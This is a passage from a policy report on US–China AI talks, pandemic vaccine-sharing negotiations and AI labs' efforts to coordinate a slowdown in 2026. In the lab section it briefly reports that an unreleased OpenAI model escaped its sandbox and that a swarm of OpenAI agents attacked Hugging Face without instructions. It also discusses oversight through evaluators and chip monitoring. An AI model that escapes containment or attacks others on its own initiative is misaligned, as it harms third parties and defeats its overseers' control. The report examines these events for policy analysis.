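American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to a Chinese commerce ministry briefing reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington. Their governments announced a continuing dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits, with another exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' published statements side by side. The statements match closely, except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese government kept "AI".

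The channel meets the four conditions easily. Both countries gain from avoiding an accidental crisis, neither has to reveal how its models work, and a government that stops receiving warnings can stop sending them. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for similar reasons, while continuing to arm. But a channel also needs agreed rules for its use. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. A government whose AI system had caused an accident might prefer to stay silent, especially if reporting it would reveal what the system could do.

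Trump said he did not want to go further because the United States was at least a year ahead and would not be "putting on brakes". "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. This is an objection about relative gains. Suppose that sharing methods for testing dangerous models would be worth 2 to the United States and 3 to China, which has more to learn. If the United States subtracts 0.7 times China's gain from its own, its net gain is −0.1. If better tests also prevented accidents worth 1 to each side, the net gain would be 0.2. The argument for secrecy is therefore strong for methods that make a model more capable and much weaker for those that only show when one is unsafe. Some methods do both, so officials would have to decide case by case.

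Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, described a wider agenda in November. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report of his speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in control. Such exchanges would go beyond warnings and begin to show how far Trump's objection extends.

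#### Why a slowdown is harder than a hotline

A slowdown would make relative position more contentious, because any terms would favour one side. If China and the United States both stopped where they are, China would stay behind until the halt ended. If the United States instead waited for China to catch up, it would lose its lead. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. A Chinese official who shares that view would interpret an American call to slow down as a request that China stay behind.

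Trump has the opposite suspicion. He said in September that "they want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". Each government can thus treat a proposal for restraint as a rival's tactic, even if its proponents are sincere. Beijing can also suspect the motives of American AI executives who favour a slower pace, since a freeze would preserve their companies' lead.

American restrictions on chips make the proposals harder to believe. Three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*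 (2026) reported that Bessent defended the American lead as the best protection against dangerous Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair or exploit them, so the lead that Bessent calls a defence may look to Chinese officials like preparation for attack. This case belongs in the upper row of Jervis's table, where defence and preparation for attack look alike.

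The chip controls can reasonably be defended if the United States expects China to misuse powerful AI or break any agreement, because slowing China down may then be safer than relying on its promises. This holds even if Chinese officials resent the controls. But the controls still make an agreement harder to negotiate, because China has less reason to accept a limit the longer it expects the United States to hold it back anyway.

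Turbov (2026) argues in *Beyond the AI arms race* that the picture of a two-player race is misleading. In his view, Washington measures leadership by computing power and the performance of its best models, while Beijing cares more about putting AI to use across its economy and public services. If that is right, each country could make concessions on what matters more to the other than to itself, and a deal might look better to both than it does on the numbers above. His team also studied 1,041 policy documents from international bodies, including the United Nations, NATO and the African Union, and found that their priorities were converging, for example on accountability and data protection.

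A government gives up little by agreeing on priorities, however, and the ones Turbov lists would not oblige anyone to hold back a more powerful model. His evidence supports cooperation on everyday uses of AI better than it supports restraint in developing the most advanced models. On advanced AI, Trump himself described the United States and China as the only leading players and added, "Whoever wins SI wins".

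#### The November meetings

The United States and China scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November 2026, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet UDN. The main development before then came from Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen. The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI must not launch major military actions by itself.

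The status of this understanding is uncertain. Neither government included it in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account was vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, quoted Xi as saying that the countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed that people must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers more kinds of operations than that agreement, but he did not say whether an officer would have to approve each attack or only the campaign as a whole.

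TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very difficult because a drone that waits for an officer's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other overnight. To verify compliance, a rival would have to read the code and confirm that the army was using it, and few generals would allow that.

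The understanding may still have some value, because commanders have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons. If both armies would do so without an agreement, exchanging assurances could ease a security dilemma without either giving up much. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that the Chinese army hopes to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. If waiting for a person to decide means losing battles, each side will want to remove that person before the other does, and an unwritten promise will not prevent this.

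### Checking an agreement about training

A limit on how powerful AI systems may become would need far more inspection. Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that the United States sees no reason to bind its industry through an international agreement when it can regulate at home. It also argues that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential training processes and model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves.

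Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security is especially severe for AI model weights, because anyone who copies the weights has the model, whereas an inspector can count warheads without acquiring one. Training details are nearly as valuable, since a rival may learn from them how to get the same results with fewer chips. American companies have as much to lose from disclosing this information as Chinese companies do.

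Other parts of AI development are easier to see. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips, which few firms can make, in buildings that use as much electricity as a city. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed a scheme for monitoring how these chips are used. Chips in large data centres would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were processing, and the developer would keep a record of how it had trained each model. Inspectors would later check that the snapshots matched the record and that the training had followed the agreed rules. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could assemble a large secret stock. The developer could keep the weights on its own premises, and the checks would run on computers that both sides trusted.

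Nobody has tried such a scheme between rival states, and it has weak points. Each side would have to trust that the chips were recording accurately, even though one of the two countries might have made them or the other side's engineers might have tampered with them. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a fixed limit on chips allows more progress each year. A company can also rent foreign data centres, like those in the American chip dispute, to train a model in a country that has not signed the agreement.

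The amount of inspection needed depends on how much a country could gain by cheating. If a few months of secret AI training could give a country a decisive military advantage, even a small chance of missing it would be unacceptable, and the necessary inspections would probably expose more than either government could tolerate. If a secret lead brought only a modest advantage that the other side could later make up, less inspection would be enough. In 1963, negotiators restricted only the nuclear tests they could detect from abroad. An agreement limiting the number of advanced chips in very large data centres would follow the same approach and have the same drawback, since developers could continue by any means it did not cover.

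## Disputes over shares of cost and benefit in public health

Two governments that can check each other's promises still have to agree on what to promise. They have a bargaining problem when several agreements would leave both better off than no agreement, but each prefers a different one. An arbitrator who could impose any one of these agreements would solve the problem. Each side would accept the smaller share if it were sure it could not have the larger one, unlike a government that refuses a deal because its rival would gain more.

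Public health offers good cases, because governments can count much of what they are sharing, such as virus samples, vaccine doses and money.

### Why a long future can delay agreement

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepted that the prospect of future dealings helps states keep their agreements, but pointed out that it can also delay their reaching one. The longer an agreement will last, the more a slightly better share is worth, so each side will hold out longer for it.

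Suppose two countries, A and B, can produce 10 units of benefit a year by cooperating, but only under one of two agreements. One gives A 6 units and B 4, and the other gives A 4 and B 6. Neither gets anything until they agree. If A gives way now, it gets 4 units a year. If it waits a year, it loses that year's 4 units, but B may give way and leave A with 6 a year from then on.

| Years in which cooperation is worth anything | A gives way now | A waits a year and B gives way | A waits a year and then gives way | Chance of B giving way that makes waiting worthwhile |
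|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 100% |
| 10 | 40 | 54 | 36 | 22% |
| 30 | 120 | 174 | 116 | 7% |

Over three years, A gains nothing by waiting, even if B is certain to give way. Over 30 years, a 7 per cent chance that B will give way is enough to make waiting worthwhile. B can reason in the same way, and together they lose 10 units for each year that both wait.

Once the countries have an agreement, the many years ahead still give them a reason to keep it. With 29 years left, even the country receiving 4 a year would lose 116 by ending cooperation, so it would not cheat for a one-time gain of 10.

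Fearon also worked out how long a standoff lasts when neither side knows when the other will give way. Suppose the agreement would last indefinitely and both governments discount future benefits at a yearly rate *r*. Winning brings an extra 2 units a year, worth 2/*r* today. While it waits, a government forgoes the 4 units a year it could have by conceding. Waiting and conceding are equally good for each government when the other's yearly chance of conceding is 4 divided by 2/*r*, or 2*r*. Since either may concede, the average wait is 1/(4*r*) years. That is 2.5 years at a discount rate of 10 per cent and 12.5 years at 2 per cent, so more patient governments take longer to agree.

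These standoffs are the slowest outcomes in the model, which also has outcomes where one side gives way at once. Fearon's most restrictive assumption is that only two agreements are possible. Real governments could often compromise, and they usually should if each knows exactly what an agreement is worth to the other. But if each is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, either may wait to show that it can manage without one, which can still cause delay even when compromises are available.

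Fearon's evidence comes mainly from trade and arms control. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the decisive concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' legal authority expired. He did not test the argument systematically, and he acknowledged that technical complexity and domestic politics also slow negotiations. He also warned against concluding from such cases that enforcement is seldom a problem, because governments bargain seriously only over promises they expect to be kept, and may never open talks on issues where they see no hope of enforcement.

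### Indonesia withholds its virus samples

For decades, countries sent influenza samples to laboratories coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO) without asking for anything in return. The laboratories tracked how the viruses were changing, and manufacturers used the samples to make vaccines. At the end of 2006 Indonesia, the country with the most serious outbreak of H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending samples. Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, reports that Indonesia stopped after an Australian company developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified samples without the consent of the countries that supplied them.

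Indonesia argued that poor countries were giving away the raw material for vaccines they could not afford. It claimed sovereignty over viruses found on its territory and wanted access to vaccines in return for samples. The United States replied that every country had a duty to share samples promptly and without conditions. The two sides disagreed over the terms of an exchange, but both stood to gain from one, since fewer samples meant poorer warning of a pandemic for everyone, including Indonesians.

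The United States and Indonesia disagreed even about what Indonesia was asking for. In 2008 the US health secretary, Mike Leavitt, accused Indonesia of wanting royalties or other payments. An adviser to the Indonesian health minister replied that the country did not want money, according to the Taipei Times (2008). He said it wanted a mechanism to make pandemic vaccines accessible to developing countries, perhaps a trust that could buy in bulk or charge poorer countries less.

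In March 2007 the United States and Japan agreed to give six developing countries, including Indonesia, $18 million towards making and stockpiling vaccines, but the standoff over virus sharing continued. Indonesia resumed some sharing that September, though *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* describes the underlying dispute as unresolved.

Indonesia's bargaining power depended on having samples that nobody else could supply. In 2016, Brazil's laws on biological materials were restricting access to samples of the Zika virus, but Brazil lost a similar advantage when the virus spread. According to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*, negotiations over access became redundant once the virus reached Puerto Rico, where American researchers could collect it themselves.

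The influenza pandemic of 2009 showed how little power most countries that supply virus samples had. Fidler (2010) explains in *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* that countries with cases of the new H1N1 strain shared samples without demanding vaccines, while rich countries ordered almost all the doses that manufacturers could make. The United States promised in September to donate 10 per cent of its purchases, but in October it postponed the donations until Americans at high risk had access. Rich countries offered doses only after they learned that the virus was mild and that adults needed only one dose, which doubled the supply.

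WHO members reached a compromise in 2011, more than four years after Indonesia stopped sharing virus samples. Under their Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, countries share samples of dangerous influenza viruses, and companies that use the system contribute money every year. In return for the samples, companies and other users also sign contracts in advance that entitle WHO to a percentage of their vaccines, antivirals or tests in a pandemic, according to WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework*.

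According to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*, the framework has raised $350 million and produced more than 100 such contracts, which cover about 11 per cent of future pandemic vaccine production. The National Academies' *Countering the Pandemic Threat Through Global Coordination on Vaccines* (2022) credits the process with rebuilding trust and helping countries share viruses in the years that followed. However, no influenza pandemic has yet tested whether the companies will deliver, or whether the governments of manufacturing countries will allow the doses to be exported.

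### COVAX and the queue for vaccines

The influenza framework did not cover COVID-19, so sharing vaccines during that pandemic was voluntary. In 2020 WHO and two international vaccine organisations launched COVAX, a scheme to buy vaccines jointly and distribute them among rich and poor countries. But COVAX let its richer members also buy directly from manufacturers, and those countries bought most of the early supply.

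| Measure | Target or forecast | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| COVAX doses worldwide by the end of 2021 | 2 billion | About 957 million |
| COVAX doses to African countries in the first half of 2021 | 66 million | 18.2 million |

By December 2021, health workers worldwide had given 9.72 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine, of which low-income countries had received 73 million, or less than 1 per cent. The worldwide figures come from *Shared health governance, mutual collective accountability, and transparency in COVAX* and *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity*, and the African figures come from *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity*.

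COVAX did better later. By the time it closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly 2 billion doses to 146 economies and prevented an estimated 2.7 million deaths in the poorer ones, according to Gavi (2023), one of the organisations that ran it. Two-dose coverage had reached 57 per cent in lower-income countries, compared with 67 per cent worldwide. But the doses arrived late, and vaccines do the most good before a virus has spread.

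The early vaccine shortfall was a commitment problem as well as a dispute over shares. Governments had endorsed sharing, but each faced voters who wanted to be vaccinated first. Some vaccine-producing countries also put their own people first. India, home to COVAX's main early supplier, restricted exports in the spring of 2021 during its own severe outbreak. This made later bargaining harder, because poorer countries had learned not to rely on voluntary promises.

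Patents may also have limited supply. India and South Africa proposed waiving intellectual property rights in October 2020, and more than 100 countries eventually backed the proposal. A waiver would have eased the dispute only to the extent that other factories had the equipment and skills to make the vaccines.

### What the Pandemic Agreement would exchange

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding, does not yet bind any country, because countries cannot sign or ratify it until they adopt an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). Negotiators left the annex for later because it was the most disputed part. The title of KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) is right that the treaty is in limbo but wrong that it has been signed.

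The planned exchange would work roughly as follows:

1. A country that detects a pathogen with pandemic potential quickly shares samples and the pathogen's genetic sequence through recognised laboratories and databases.
2. Scientists and companies use them to develop vaccines, treatments and tests.
3. Participating manufacturers sign binding contracts with WHO.
4. In a pandemic emergency, each of them gives WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of its production as it comes off the line. It donates at least 10 per cent of production and reserves the rest of the share at affordable prices.
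5. WHO distributes these supplies according to need, with particular attention to developing countries.

A company producing 100 million doses a month would thus aim to provide 20 million, at least half of them free.

A country that shares a sample in the first days of an outbreak may wait months for a vaccine in return. Suerie Moon, a global health scholar in Geneva, told KBIA that countries in the global south want "ironclad guarantees" that they will receive vaccines later if they share samples now. Some want to put the sample data in a database open only to users who register and sign contracts with WHO.

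Wealthier countries want scientists everywhere to have quick access to pathogen data. They can point to January 2020, when Chinese scientists posted the genome of the new coronavirus in a public database and vaccine developers started work almost at once. David Reddy, who heads an international association of drug companies, said that this had worked "incredibly well". Open access did speed up research, but it also deprives the supplying country of leverage, because a company that already has the sequence has less reason to promise anything in return.

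A compromise looks possible in principle. Companies could sign standing contracts before an outbreak, and registered users could then download a sequence within minutes. The difficult parts are deciding what to do about users who refuse to sign and agreeing on the details that determine how much each side gives. Negotiators had yet to settle which manufacturers would participate, which pathogens the annex would cover, and which laboratories and databases would handle the material.

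#### The talks in late 2026

Negotiators missed their original May 2026 deadline for the annex and gave themselves another year. An eighth round of talks in September ended without consensus. Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that the atmosphere was calm, convergence was slow, and delegations saw no reason to rush given the stakes. The account comes from the Third World Network, an advocacy group close to developing countries. Also in September, India pressed for fair benefit-sharing at the UN General Assembly, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system*.

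The ninth round ended on 13 November, again without a final text. The co-chairs, from Brazil and France, spoke of significant progress and a constructive mood, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Three more rounds are due in January, February and March. Members still aim to have the annex ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

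Fearon's argument predicts the delegations' reluctance to hurry. The annex could govern every future pandemic, so its terms are worth fighting over, while another year of talks seems to do little harm. If the chance of a pandemic in any given year were 2 per cent, a year's delay would have a 1 in 50 chance of doing great harm and would otherwise do none. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told delegates, "The deadline is not May. The deadline is the next pandemic." He has a point, but nobody knows when the next pandemic will come, so it doesn't force concessions as the expiry of American authority did in 1967. The definitions are also technically difficult, which probably explains some of the delay, and an outsider cannot easily tell careful drafting from holding out.

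#### The United States leaves WHO

In January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from WHO and stop taking part in the pandemic negotiations. The American government says the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article in a Canadian outlet critical of the agreement. WHO lost its largest government donor, and the agreement will lack a country with some of the world's most important vaccine manufacturers.

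With an open database, American laboratories could use sequences from WHO members even though the United States has left the organization and would owe nothing in return. This gives poorer countries another argument for contracts. American companies might sign such contracts voluntarily, but Washington could still restrict exports in an emergency. Because the United States could still benefit from outside the WHO, its departure is hard to treat as the kind of bargaining move Fearon describes. A government holding out for better terms keeps negotiating, but one that leaves may expect to do better alone than under any terms on offer.

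### Why smallpox was easier

The Soviet Union and the United States worked together to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War. The Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed a worldwide campaign in 1958, and his country donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. An American, Donald Henderson, directed the intensified programme that WHO began in 1967, and the United States paid for vaccination in much of West and Central Africa. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

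The two governments did not need to trust each other much, because neither had to give the other anything of military value and each could count the cases for itself. According to former Soviet scientists, their country's secret weapons programme worked on smallpox during and after the campaign.

| | Smallpox eradication | Pandemic preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $300 million from 1967 to 1979, roughly a third of it foreign aid | More than $30 billion a year, by a 2022 estimate from WHO and the World Bank |
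| Visible results | The disease caused an obvious rash, and falling numbers of cases showed progress | Success means that an outbreak does not spread, which few people notice |
| End point | Countries could stop vaccinating once the virus was gone | New pathogens will keep appearing |
| What there was to divide | Little, because the vaccine was old, cheap and plentiful | Scarce early doses, patents, profits and control over data |

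The United States spent about $150 million protecting itself from smallpox in 1968 alone, more than all the foreign aid to the intensified eradication campaign. It could have paid for all of that aid and recovered the money within about a year of ending its own precautions. Donors were still slow to contribute, so the low cost did not eliminate free riding. But it made how the cost was divided less important, because even a country that paid more than its fair share gained far more than it paid.

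The end point also reduced the incentive to hold out. Governments were negotiating over a campaign of about a decade, after which the benefit would continue without further payments. The annex would set obligations with no obvious end. This difference corresponds to the 10-year and 30-year rows in the earlier example.

Visible results seem to matter even when the vaccine is cheap and the goal is eradication. The polio campaign meets both conditions, but most infected people have no paralysis, so the virus can spread for months before anyone notices. The campaign originally aimed to finish by 2000 and has missed that date by decades. Wars and local resistance to vaccination have also delayed it, so polio is only rough evidence that visibility matters.

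Of these differences, scarcity best explains the dispute over the annex. Sending doses to India in the 1960s did not deprive children in Moscow or Chicago, but in the first months of a new pandemic, every dose sent abroad leaves one fewer for voters at home. Pandemic planners cannot set an end point for their work, but they can reduce scarcity by building factories before they need them.

### Whether a claim to a fair share is an obstacle

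Indonesian officials would deny that their demand was an obstacle. *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008), which sets out Indonesia's position, treats the dispute as evidence of an unresolved imbalance between rich, technologically advanced countries and poor agricultural ones. Irwin, discussing the same case, asks "whose security for whom?" Jakob (2020), in *Norm Conflicts in Global Health*, also traces Indonesia's policy partly to growing frustration with inequality.

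On this view, free sharing was never neutral because it favoured countries with vaccine factories, and those countries were also holding out when they refused binding terms. *What vaccine inequity has taught us* supports the complaint, reporting that vaccination rates at the end of 2021 were 75 per cent in high-income countries and below 2 per cent in some low-income ones. A government that accepts free sharing once may also find it harder to ask for better terms later.

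Fidler replied in 2008 that Indonesia had borrowed its legal argument from a treaty meant for a different problem. The Convention on Biological Diversity protects resources that communities have conserved and cultivated, such as useful plants. Nobody in Indonesia had cultivated H5N1, and the world wanted to get rid of it. That weakens Indonesia's claim to own the virus, but not its claim to fair treatment by those who profit from its samples. A country need not have cultivated a virus to object when others sell it products made from those samples.

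Withholding samples is harder to defend than the demand itself. It endangers people at home and people in other poor countries, who have done nothing to deserve the risk. It is also an unreliable way to obtain justice, because a country's leverage has little to do with what it deserves. Indonesia had leverage because it had a virus that everyone feared, and Brazil lost its leverage once its virus had spread to other countries.

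Fairness also has practical value, because Fearon's model implies that an even agreement between equally powerful states is the easiest to enforce. The side with the worse terms is more tempted to break them. Suppose a country could gain 10 units once by withholding a crucial sample, but would lose its share of an agreement it expects to last eight more years. If that share is worth 1 unit a year, the country would lose only 8 units and so would withhold the sample, whereas at 4 units a year it would lose 32 and so would share it. A country that would suffer badly without any agreement may tolerate a poor share, but it would have little reason to stay in an emergency, when others would be relying on it.

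Negotiators therefore have reason to settle shares before an outbreak, while no country knows whether it will be the one with the virus. This helps only partly, because everyone already knows which countries have the factories. Contracts signed in advance, as in the influenza framework, give the supplier of a sample a firmer guarantee than a promise of later generosity. A fixed term with a review after, say, ten years would lower the stakes of the first bargain, but it would also weaken countries' incentive to keep their commitments, which comes from expecting to deal with each other far into the future.

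None of these terms would stop a frightened government from blocking exports. The Independent Panel (2025), which grew out of an international review of the response to COVID-19, recommends that regions develop and manufacture more of their own vaccines, treatments and tests. More factories in more places would reduce disputes over supply and make each region less dependent on other regions' promises. But these factories are expensive to keep ready between pandemics, and the countries in a region would still have to agree on who pays for them and who gets the first doses.

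## Why rival AI firms struggle to bind one another

Companies that need to rely on each other usually sign a contract. Unlike governments, they can then ask a court to make whichever side breaks it pay damages. Rival AI developers cannot safely arrange a joint slowdown this way, because American courts will not enforce a contract that breaks competition law, and a written promise to hold back products could become evidence against every firm that signed it. A developer may sincerely prefer a joint slowdown to a race and still be unable to make a promise that its rivals would believe and that its investors and the law would allow.

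### What makes cooperation likelier

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who were then working with OpenAI, identified five factors that make a firm more likely to cooperate on safety. One is the firm's confidence in its rival, and the other four correspond to the payoffs in a game like the prisoner's dilemma.

| Factor | What it means |
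|---|---|
| High trust | The firm expects its rival to cooperate |
| Shared upside | Each gains a lot if both cooperate |
| Low exposure | A firm loses little if it cooperates alone |
| Low advantage | A firm gains little by defecting while its rival cooperates |
| Shared downside | Each loses a lot if neither cooperates |

Trust alone would not help in the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this report. But suppose outside evaluators would soon expose a firm that secretly sped up, which cuts the payoff for speeding up alone from 4 to 2, and customers would reward a firm for holding back alone, which raises that payoff from 0 to 0.5. A firm would then do better to hold back if it thought the chance of its rival doing the same was more than one in three.

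One early attempt at restraint did little to change these payoffs. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) points out that the charter does not define such a project or specify how close to AGI it must be. The paper adds that keeping the promise might break competition law, since the rival would have to agree to the help.

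In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no laboratory paused. None could be confident that the others would follow, according to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

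### Promises and actions in 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, once pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop developing more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company reasoned that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, the world could end up less safe. It was free to make the change because it had made the pledge to the public in general, and no rival had promised anything in return.

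In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Its conditions, which Felstead sets out, were demanding. Several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms and check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what would trigger and end the pause and who would settle disputes.

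In a July statement, "Pacing the Frontier", senior employees of several leading laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Employees cannot commit their companies by signing the statement, but it is good evidence that people inside the companies saw the obstacle.

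OpenAI then acted alone in August, pausing some of its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that the firms might find it hard to agree.

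#### Amodei's proposal and the replies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the most detailed proposal on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to control it. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He proposed three steps:

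1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, like that of an employee, to check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

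Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, without waiting for anyone else. Amodei considers them the key to verifying any later promise about pace. He was asking companies only to take enough time to make their models safe and have outsiders confirm it, not to halt training.

Altman replied the same day, saying that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, also expressed support.

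Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This would be a much weaker restraint than a slowdown, because it would do little to prevent accidents during testing, like the one at Hugging Face, or to stop companies from using unreleased models to build better ones.

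Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together because each firm could take its own precautions. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Relying on each firm to take its own precautions works for problems that would damage the firm's own product, but it gives the firm little reason to accept a delay that mainly protects other people.

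#### The White House accord

President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. Two weeks later, on 29 September, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Forbes' *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026). Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

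The accord brought in Meta, whose head had seen no need for a joint slowdown, and it may make audits normal across the industry. But it does little to solve the commitment problem, because a company that withdraws faces no fixed penalty. Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that even one company abandoning its voluntary commitments would endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

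#### The delays announced in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

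He called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it by pausing for six weeks while its rival kept working at full speed. The delay probably set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, since it continued smaller-scale research during that time, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains.

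Anthropic will also test a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model to help improve future ones. Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference suggests that a firm may accept a much longer wait when its rivals must wait too. Anthropic describes its own wait as an experiment, though, and a company that is ahead may also have selfish reasons to want a long wait for everyone.

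In an essay published a few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they said that OpenAI had put itself at a real competitive disadvantage in September when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. They wanted shared thresholds that a more capable model could pass only with sufficient safeguards, so that careful companies would not fall behind. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI had taken a step similar to Anthropic's delay with its next flagship model.

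| Measure | Who endorsed it | Who promised it | What had happened by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower progress | The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, and Hassabis | No firm promised a particular pace | OpenAI and Anthropic each paused or delayed some training |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Anthropic and OpenAI | Evaluators had begun work at Anthropic |
| Common limits on capabilities | Anthropic and OpenAI | No firm | The two companies had asked for them in separate essays |
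| Internal controls and outside audits | The six firms that signed the accord | The same six, voluntarily | Results not yet clear |

The companies have thus gone furthest with measures that each can take alone. Even the evaluators do not seem to have all the access they were offered. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are not providing full employee-like access, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. If so, they face the same trade-off between inspection and secrecy that states face in arms control.

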